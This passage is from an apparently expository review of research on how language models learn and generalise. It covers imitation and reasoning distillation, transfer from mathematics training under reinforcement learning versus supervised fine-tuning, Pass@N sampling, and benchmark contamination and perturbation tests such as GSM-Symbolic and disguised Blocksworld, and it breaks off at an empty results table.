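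Correct behaviour alone would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which also requires an explanation of that behaviour. A machine could store a language of only four sentences, such as "Ann sees Bill", "Bill sees Ann", "Ann sees Ann" and "Bill sees Bill", as a list. It would seem perfectly systematic, but the list would not explain why it had all four sentences and not just three. As with Ned Block's lookup machine, the question is how the system gets its answers. In practice, a tester can check whether success on one combination predicts success on the others, which it often did not in Lake and Baroni's network.

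### What counts as having learned a language

Mahowald and colleagues argued in 2024 that models had mastered the form of language well before they mastered its uses. Models the size of GPT-2 already had substantial grammatical ability, but their sentences often made little sense. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones. Models also handled the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but could struggle to infer from it that better syntax means better semantics.

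Those examples are out of date, since current models solve hard problems in mathematics. The claim is more accurate as history, because large models wrote good English before they reasoned dependably. But the order depends on which abilities one compares, and some uses of language come before some points of grammar. A TinyStories model with 2.5 million weights could work out that a tired person goes to bed, while GPT-2 still got about a fifth of the question pairs wrong. The order is therefore weak evidence that models learn form separately, since it may only reflect which tests were harder.

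Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, thinks linguists have been applying the wrong standard to models: "What counts is use!" He points out that his five-year-old is a highly competent speaker but can't draw the tree diagrams of a particular theory of grammar, a failing for which some critics fault models. As evidence that models can use language, he cites a study in which one passed the Turing test, and ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The number of users is weaker evidence than he suggests, because people also credited Eliza with intelligence. Lupyan himself notes that models trained only to predict text make poor conversation partners, and that the public took little interest in GPT-3 until OpenAI had fine-tuned it into ChatGPT.

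The cognitive neurobiologist Johan Bolhuis and colleagues call language models useless for linguistics. They argue that the models are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, whereas human language comes from an internal system that builds phrases inside phrases. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to 25 commentaries in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system that learns from strings can still come to represent more than strings, just as children learn from sound but know more about language than its sounds. They cite experiments on questions like the one about the man and the book. In 2018, networks trained to convert statements into questions learned the wrong rule, which moves the first auxiliary. In 2025, models trained on the same data to predict each next word learned the right one.

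That is good evidence that a network can learn a rule about structure from next-word prediction. However, Yang and colleagues point out that most such successes used artificial data. Their own transformers stayed near chance on questions after training on ordinary speech and writing. Futrell and Mahowald also concede that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and do not always generalise as people do.

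Another critic, Philip Resnik, accepts that models may behave much like people but doubts that they work in the same way. He points out that sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from studying a shark. Both sides can therefore accept that a model might use language well without processing it the way people do.

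They show less clearly how much else that route has to include. Lupyan counts inferring what people think, arranging to work together and persuading as part of using language. By that standard, a model that has learned to use language has learned a good deal besides grammar, and the TinyStories models, though fluent, have only begun to learn to use language.

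## Fine-tuning experiments: copying a stronger model, and carrying a skill to other subjects

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a lot in pre-training. Researchers can test the model before and after adding one kind of training to see which other abilities change along with the trained skill. They can't do this with a small network trained only on a sliding puzzle, because it has no other abilities.

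### Copying ChatGPT's answers

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, other groups fine-tuned smaller, openly available models on its answers. One group claimed to have reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested what models learn from this kind of training. They took base models (models fresh from pre-training) with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights and trained them on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT answers that people had posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from a sharing website.

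About 70 paid raters then compared answers from the copies and ChatGPT to 255 new requests, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, problem solving and programming, the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data didn't.

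One question was how "actor-critic" algorithms improve on REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning method. REINFORCE adjusts the learner's choices directly from the rewards it collects, while actor-critic methods add a critic, which makes learning steadier by estimating how good each situation is. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly. The copy's answer had the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, but it stated that standard REINFORCE "uses a separate critic for each action", when in fact it has no critic. A rater who didn't know the subject could easily have missed the error.

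The copies came very close to ChatGPT in style. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, and the best-trained copy did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same requests a second time, it gave a list 83% of the time.

Copying a single task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, then trained models only on those. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions.

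| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Six thousand examples can't have contained the answers to most of the test questions. The narrow copies probably learned to state facts they already knew as the short answers the test accepts. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge from pre-training. The broad copies may have declined partly because the test requires an exact match, which a chatty reply can miss.

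The experiment is strong evidence that a model can learn to sound convincing without the knowledge behind it, and that ordinary raters may not notice. It is weaker evidence about the limits of imitation in general, because the imitating models were small by today's standards, were fine-tuned on about a thousandth as much text as they saw in pre-training, and mostly copied finished answers without the steps that led to them.

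### Copying a teacher's reasoning

Developers now also distil reasoning models by training a student on their long chains of thought, so that it learns to reproduce the teacher's steps as well as its conclusions. Two recent studies seem to disagree about what students learn from this.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether student models learn when to think hard. The first idiom in the title refers to a man who copied the way people walked in the city of Handan and forgot how to walk himself. The test used problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday judgments about causes that earlier studies had timed people solving. A model that adjusts its effort as people do should write more on the problems that took people longer.

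The teacher, DeepSeek R1, tended to reason longer on problems that took people longer to solve, with an average correlation of 0.64. Its six students averaged only 0.34. Ordinary models of the same families and sizes, which had not learned from R1, averaged 0.53, so distillation seems to have made the match worse. Hu and colleagues also found that, relative to their accuracy, the students wrote about 2.44 times as many tokens as their ordinary counterparts. They conclude that a student lengthens its answers by the same factor however hard the problem is. Their calculation can't show this, because it uses each model's averages and doesn't compare easy problems with hard ones.

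The students nevertheless solved more problems, averaging 90.0% accuracy compared with 85.7% for the ordinary models, and all six outscored their counterparts. On syllogisms, the average rose from 83.9% to 96.4%. Hu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for the teacher's more human pattern of effort, but they had only one teacher trained that way, and it was nearly ten times the size of the largest student.

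In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) took a distilled student's answers to new questions and calculated how likely three models were to produce each sentence at that point: the teacher, the student before distillation, and the student after it. These probabilities place each sentence in one of four groups. The probabilities below are invented to show how the sorting works.

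| Group | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the teacher | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| From the original student | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shared by all | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Boosted by distillation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The students answered questions from a mathematics competition and a graduate-level science test. On average, over 70% of the sentences at a given point in an answer were either from the teacher or boosted. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the beginning, where the model analyses the question and plans. They were also more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. In the smaller models, however, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers, so distillation had also strengthened some of the students' existing unhelpful habits.

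Liu and colleagues also tested whether the teacher's sentences cause correct answers or are only correlated with them. From several teacher answers to each training question, they chose the one with the most sentences typical of the teacher and untypical of the student. Students trained on these answers scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher on average than students trained on randomly chosen ones. This is better evidence than the correlation that the sentences help, but choosing answers by the number of such sentences also favours long answers, and length may account for part of the gain.

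The two studies' results are compatible because they measured different things. Suppose a pupil learns from a teacher to begin every problem by restating it and making a plan, and then solves more hard problems but wastes time on easy ones. Hu and colleagues would count the wasted time as a failure to learn the teacher's judgment, while Liu and colleagues would count the planning as something the pupil did learn. The distilled students learned more than the teacher's style, since they solved more problems, but they did not learn when the extra work was worthwhile.

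### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

A student model that improves in the subject its teacher demonstrated may or may not have gained an ability that other subjects share. To find out, researchers train a model on one subject and test it on others. Scores in different subjects tend to rise together from one released model to the next, but developers train those models on many subjects at once, so the scores can't show how training on one subject affects performance in another.

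Researchers usually train the model on mathematics because a program can check the final answer. If the model then improves at programming and science too, the training probably strengthened something all three subjects share. If only mathematics improves, the gain is narrow. Other abilities may also get worse, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

The training can be supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's working or reinforcement learning. In the form of reinforcement learning that most of these studies use, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each attempt with the others:

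advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, they have the same score and the model can't learn from the differences between them. The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this training can improve it.

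Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two kinds of training on the same problems. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The other learned by reinforcement, guided only by the correct final answers.

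| Test (percentage score) | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval, obeying exact instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
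| HaluEval, spotting false answers | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics and science. The one trained by reinforcement learning also improved or held steady on everything else in the table, while the one trained by imitation got worse at programming and following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 models released by other groups, though those models also differed in size, design and training data.

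To compare models, Huan and colleagues devised a Transferability Index, which is a model's average relative gain on other tests divided by its average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. On tests that need little reasoning, the index was +29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for the supervised copy in the table. But relative gains exaggerate changes from a low starting score. The reinforcement learning model's rise in CoQA from 10.0 to 28.2 accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total gain behind the +29.3, and without it the index would be about 5. A model of this size that scores only 10% on questions about a given passage is probably failing to answer in the expected form. Training on mathematics may have taught it to give an answer and stop, which is useful but isn't a gain in reasoning.

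The harm from supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on that one test. Huan and colleagues suggest a reason for it, based on how the models responded to a request for a resignation email. They checked how highly the base model ranked each token that the trained models wrote. The ranking had changed for only 14 tokens in the response of the model trained by reinforcement learning, but for 158 in the imitator's response, including many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The imitator had carried over the teacher's way of working through mathematics to a task that didn't need it.

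They also measured how far training had shifted the models' internal activity, but this measure explains less. On tests that need little reasoning, the average shift was 36.9 for the model trained by reinforcement and 38.2 for the imitator, a small difference given the large gap between their scores.

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, split reasoning into five skills: calculating, listing all the possibilities, simulating a process, recalling facts, and finding errors. They gave models problems that each rely mainly on one skill, such as finding the second largest prime factor of 49,766. Reinforcement learning left the five skills in balance. Supervised fine-tuning raised one or two sharply and pushed others, such as simulation and listing, below the base model's level. Neither kind of training helped much with tasks that need little reasoning. The study shares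 a base model and an author with Huan and colleagues' study, so it adds detail more than independent support.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) offers a more independent check. Its models learned, first by imitation and then by reinforcement, to produce mathematical counterexamples that a program could verify. They improved on four standard tests of mathematical reasoning with the reinforcement stage. This is transfer between mathematical skills, which are closer to each other than mathematics is to programming.

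### Subjects that gain and subjects that do not

Skills learned through reinforcement learning don't always carry over to other subjects. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The models improved steadily on unfamiliar mathematics, from school word problems to competition questions, but gained very little in programming and science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles that involve working out who lives in which house.

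One possible reason is that models already know more about some subjects than others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models on each of six subjects, using 3,000 examples per subject. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on a different subject. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting the output of code, and answering questions about tables only when trained on that same subject. The researchers think this is because pre-training text contains a great deal of mathematics, programming and science, so almost any practice in reasoning brings out what the model has already learned, while in less familiar subjects it has to learn something new. This is plausible, but Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5's training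 text, so the researchers could not measure how familiar each subject was.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) found much the same with a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The model got better at mathematics whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, though puzzles helped least. Its logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless it trained on those subjects.

These results make mathematics a poor subject for detecting general competence in Qwen models. A model that gets better at mathematics after training on puzzles must have already known most of the mathematics, because the puzzles don't teach it. Improvement on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle after training on mathematics would be better evidence of a shared ability, but there was little of it in these experiments.

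### The same training on two base models

Most of this evidence comes from one family of models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with the same reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved on the MATH500 test, but their scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics.

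| Test (percentage score) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, mathematics | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| CodeContests, programming | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench, planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse, calling other programs | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Some of the eight differences are too small to mean much, but several are large. A researcher who tested only Qwen would have concluded that mathematics helps with planning and hurts tool use, but Gemma showed the reverse. One weakness of the comparison is that Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen model had only been pre-trained and so had more to gain from any practice in answering questions.

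The measured transfer can also depend heavily on the test procedure. Before training, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 54.3% on ACPBench here but only 10.7% in the study by Huan and colleagues. After reinforcement learning, the scores were nearly the same, at 66.1% and 65.4%. The measured gain was therefore about 12 points in one study and 55 in the other, and most of the larger gain is probably due to how the researchers posed the questions or read the answers.

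Some of the losses also occurred because the model's output took the wrong form, even though it could still do the task. In one ToolUse example, the user wanted five facts about axolotls, which the model had to request from another program. Qwen made the right request both before and after its mathematics training. After training, however, it kept going, making up the rest of the exchange and repeating the request, so the test marked it wrong.

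Supervised fine-tuning did more damage. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on ten and better on four. Both models scored 0.0% on HaluEval, where the model must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether an answer is false. A model with no relevant knowledge should still get about half right by guessing, so the models were almost certainly not giving a usable "Yes" or "No". Their scores are therefore weak evidence about whether they could still recognise a false statement.

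The comparison with reinforcement learning is also not quite equal. On AIME 2024, imitation raised Qwen's score from 14.3% to 63.0%, while reinforcement raised it only to 33.1%. Cheng and colleagues also set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, 50 times as high for the supervised training. Some of the extra forgetting may come from changing the model more rather than from imitation itself. Several studies have found that supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's mathematics tends to narrow a model, but they don't show that this narrowing is unavoidable.

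### How training can change the choice of strategy

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by dividing problem solving into two steps. The model selects a strategy, such as algebra or listing every case, and then carries it out. The probability of success on a problem is therefore a sum over the strategies that can work:

P(success) = Σ P(choosing the strategy) × P(carrying it out correctly)

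The theory mainly concerns how reinforcement learning selects among strategies. Training rewards whatever strategies succeed on the training problems, and the resulting preference carries over to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. In the idealised case where training runs to completion, only the best-supported strategies remain, in the same proportions to one another as before.

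Suppose that algebra and listing each work on every mathematics problem in the training data, and that a new planning task can be solved by listing or by simulating each step. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that two models, A and B, always carry out a strategy correctly. Before training, both solve the planning task 40% of the time, but in different ways.

| Strategy | Solves the planning task? | A before | A after | B before | B after |
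|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | No | 30% | 50% | 30% | 75% |
| Listing | Yes | 30% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Simulation | Yes | 10% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Guessing | No | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Success on the planning task | | 40% | 50% | 40% | 25% |

The same training stops both models from simulating and guessing, but does not change how often each uses algebra relative to listing. Model A improves because it already listed as often as it used algebra. Model B had relied on simulation, so it gets worse. The models were equally good before training, and neither learns a new strategy or loses the ability to carry out an old one.

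In this theory, supervised fine-tuning does more harm because it supports only the strategies that the teacher demonstrated. If the teacher always used algebra, both models would learn to use only algebra and would score 0% on the planning task. The theory would also explain why imitation hurt Gemma more than Qwen. The teacher was a larger Qwen model, so its strategies were probably closer to the ones the Qwen student already tended to use.

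To test whether training changes Qwen's strategies, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after it on each of 240 questions. A language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped the ones that matched. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, but after training all 16 answers used binary search.

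About 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. These strategies may not be new to the model, because a strategy the base model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of not appearing in 16 attempts.

This supports the idea that training shifts the choice of strategy, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. Cheng and colleagues compared strategies only in Qwen, so they have not shown that Gemma's different results came from different starting preferences. The theory can also explain any gain or loss on a test after the fact. A stronger test of the theory would be to measure two models' strategies before training and predict which abilities each would gain and lose.

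*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its experiments varied the topic and the approach of the fine-tuning examples separately. This is possible because a problem about triangles and one about prime numbers may be solved by the same kind of argument, while two problems about triangles may need different ones. In all 40 comparisons, across five base models and a range of target problems, examples that shared the target's approach helped more than examples that shared its topic, even though the same-topic examples were closer to the target in wording. This is good evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than surface statistics, at least within mathematics, though accuracy alone can't show what changed inside the models.

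### Many attempts at the same problem

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing strategies more likely, the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. This bears on Steven Byrnes's argument that models get their abilities mainly by imitating human text. Researchers test it with *Pass@N*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails N times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so

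Pass@N = the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ over all problems.

A test might have one easy problem, which the base model solves 30% of the time, and one hard problem, which it solves 1% of the time. Training could raise the success rate on the easy problem to 80% but lower it to zero on the hard one, by removing a rare strategy that the hard problem needs.

| | Easy problem, one attempt | Hard problem, one attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
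|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 82% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model does much better than the base model with one attempt but much worse with 100. With 100 attempts, the base model has a 63% chance of solving the hard problem at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Pass@N for large N therefore depends mainly on problems the model rarely solves. Training can also raise pass@N. If the base model solved the hard problem once in 10,000 attempts and training raised that to once in 100, the chance of solving it within 100 attempts would rise from 1% to 63%, again without any new strategy.

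Cheng and colleagues found both patterns when they sampled 1,024 answers to each problem. After mathematics training, Qwen's Pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.7% to 33.5%, but its Pass@1024 fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. On BoxNet, which tests planning how to move boxes to their targets, its Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's Pass@1 on BoxNet fell from 9.1% to 7.3% while its Pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%, so it solved more problems at least once but got fewer answers right overall. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning enabled their models to solve a wider range of logic puzzles.

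The fall on AIME is weak evidence that training destroyed an ability, because it comes from two of the 30 problems. The base model had solved one of them in three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in one, so the difference could easily be chance. Lucky guesses could also inflate the scores. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program picking at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. On GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice, the base model reached 100%. Cheng and colleagues note that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change such comparisons.

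Lucky guessing is a less likely explanation on BoxNet, where a correct answer is a whole sequence of moves. In one problem, the model had to deliver three boxes and first move the blue one to a neighbouring square. Gemma never solved it in 1,024 attempts before its mathematics training and solved it 749 times afterwards. That is a large gain on a task quite unlike the training problems, but it doesn't prove that Gemma learned a new strategy. A model that succeeds up to about three times in a thousand could plausibly fail 1,024 times in a row, so the base model may already have had a working strategy that it hardly ever used. To rule that out, researchers would have to know that nothing in its pre-training text could have taught it such a strategy.

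## Tests with altered, disguised or new questions

Testers usually can't check whether a model has seen a question before, but they can change the question. A tester takes a question the model answers correctly, keeps the required ability the same, and changes something that only a narrow pathway would depend on, such as the exact wording or the usual rule. If the score holds up, the model didn't need what changed, but a drop means it probably did, provided that the new version is no harder than the old one. Most disputes about these tests are about whether the new version is harder.

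The table shows four versions of one school problem. The third comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), and the first is the same problem without the added detail. The second and fourth are invented for illustration.

| Version | Correct answer | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 190 | |
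| Maya picks 37 plums, then 61, then twice the first number. | 172 | 190, from a stored answer |
| As in the first version, but five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. | 190 | 185, from a habit of using every number |
| As in the first version, but all the numbers are in base 9. | 212 | 190, from the usual rules of addition |

In base 9, each place is worth nine times the one to its right, so 44 means 4 × 9 + 4, or 40 in ordinary numbers. The total is 173, which is written 212 in base 9. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 185 to the third version.

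### Changed names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues started from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also wrote longer versions. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A longer version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, making the total $24, and a still longer one also takes 25% off bills over $10, making it $18.

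They tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
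| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered most scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also proposed that the models were reproducing steps they had seen in training rather than reasoning logically.

Some of the drops in the second column may be due to chance. A model that scores 85% on 100 questions could easily score between 78% and 92% on another 100 of the same kind. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original questions as exact in their significance test. When other researchers objected, Mirzadeh's team conceded that the drops would not be significant under the critics' assumptions.

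Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows some questions to be harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. When they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. One of the eight, Phi-2, did as well on the new problems as on the old when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

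A drop in score when clauses are added is also weak evidence of narrowness, because the clauses add steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete four steps 81% of the time and eight steps only 66% of the time, even if it reasons the same way throughout. In any case, o1-preview's score hardly changed.

### Irrelevant details

An irrelevant detail adds no steps, so the large drops in the last column are harder to explain away. Some of the errors were plain mistakes. One problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year and asks what Liam should pay now for 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Giving models eight solved versions of the same problem that left out the irrelevant detail generally didn't help.

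Other added details may have been ambiguous, since a reader might reasonably think that a fact is in a question because it matters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this idea on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's group worked, had not released its questions with irrelevant details, so Claude wrote 945 new ones. All three models did much worse on these than on the plain questions. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 questions whose added details it judged irrelevant. In one of them, the added detail was that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls. On these 117 questions, scores fell by no more than two points, which could be due to chance.

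The filter could also have removed unambiguous questions that the tested models get wrong. If GPT-5.5 tends to make the same mistakes as those models, it would call a detail ambiguous in just those cases where the detail misleads them. For example, it rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a careful person would probably ignore when working out today's price. But a second, more lenient model kept 36% of the questions, and the drop still disappeared. This is fairly good evidence that the newer models can ignore clearly irrelevant details. It also casts doubt on the original result, because the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024 no longer showed the drop either.

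### Newly written questions

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. It makes scores hard to interpret because a model that has seen the answers may answer correctly without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Developers often delete training passages that share long runs of words with a known test, but this can miss reworded or translated copies. Tracing an answer to its source could help, but it requires access to the training data.

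A tester can avoid the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They took more care than most to make the new test as hard as the old one, matching the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also asked 19 people to pick out the one new problem in groups of five. These people were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones in the same time, so the new problems were if anything slightly easier.

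Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, with the Phi and Mistral families among the most affected. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, which it cannot have done by recalling stored answers.

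Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models might have done so well either because their developers kept the test out of the training data or because the models learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. The second explanation is more likely, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A model can therefore have seen a test in training and still have the ability it tests. But a new test of school arithmetic can't distinguish general ability from a mechanism that works only for school arithmetic.

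### Changed rules and rare answers

Changing the rules is a stricter test, because a mechanism that works only for the usual rules will fail. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on familiar tasks and on versions with a changed rule, such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. There were 11 tasks, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models did substantially worse under the changed rules but usually better than chance.

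A model might fail because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions to check its understanding. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the task, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. But the new rule could still be harder to apply. People who have added in base 10 all their lives would also make more mistakes in base 9, which wouldn't show that they can't add. A fair comparison would give people the same pairs of tasks and compare their drop in performance with the model's. It would also give them enough time, because a person who understands place value can slowly work out a sum in base 9, while someone who has only memorised the addition table cannot.

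In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues varied how common the task or its answer was and kept the procedure the same. Varoquaux gives an example from the paper in a column for the French newspaper *Les Echos*. The formula (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears all over the internet, while (7/5)x + 31 has no special use. Both take one multiplication, one division and one addition, so a model that can do the first but not the second must be relying on something besides arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to training on text prediction, which rewards predicting whatever is common.

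This design largely avoids the objection about difficulty, since the two calculations are almost equally hard on paper. It also tests Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues' prediction that performance should fall as the relevant material becomes rarer. But a person who has often converted temperatures would also be quicker with the familiar formula. Even a large gap would show only that the model relies partly on memory, not that it lacks a general method.

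### Planning puzzles in disguise

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges coloured blocks, one at a time, into a given set of stacks. Its rules appear in many textbooks, so a model might solve it by recalling similar examples. Researchers disguised it by replacing the ordinary words for moves and conditions with unrelated ones. This doesn't change the shortest solution, so a planner that uses only the stated rules should do equally well on both versions.

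*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, treats the result as some of the strongest evidence that language models can't reason in general. Larger models did better on the ordinary puzzle, but even the largest scored almost nothing on the disguised one. The essay also points out a serious flaw in the disguise. In one version, an object could "feast" another object, which isn't normal English grammar, and another version used random strings of letters that a person could hardly follow either. The models therefore had to cope with misleading or unreadable language as well as plan.

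Later in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both versions. The essay's author added a note that this should move readers significantly towards thinking that language models can reason in general. This change of mind was reasonable, because the author had named the disguised puzzle in advance as a test that larger models kept failing. Success is also more informative than failure, because the disguise gave models several reasons to fail besides poor planning, but to succeed, a model had to handle the strange words and also plan. Even so, o1-preview could have used a mechanism that works only on puzzles of this type.

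### Easy questions asked many times

By November 2026 AI had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but leading models still sometimes miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four. The four questions in one family show words in coloured letters and ask, respectively, for the colours of each word's second letter, third letter, vowels and second consonant.

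Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score for a family is the chance that four answers to each of its four questions, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. If c of the six answers to a question are right, that question contributes

(number of ways to choose 4 from c) / (number of ways to choose 4 from 6).

A model that gets one answer to one question wrong still has 23 of 24 answers correct, or 96%. The family's score is only 1/3, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose 4 of the 6 answers leave out the wrong one.

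| Model | One try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right, mathematics and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
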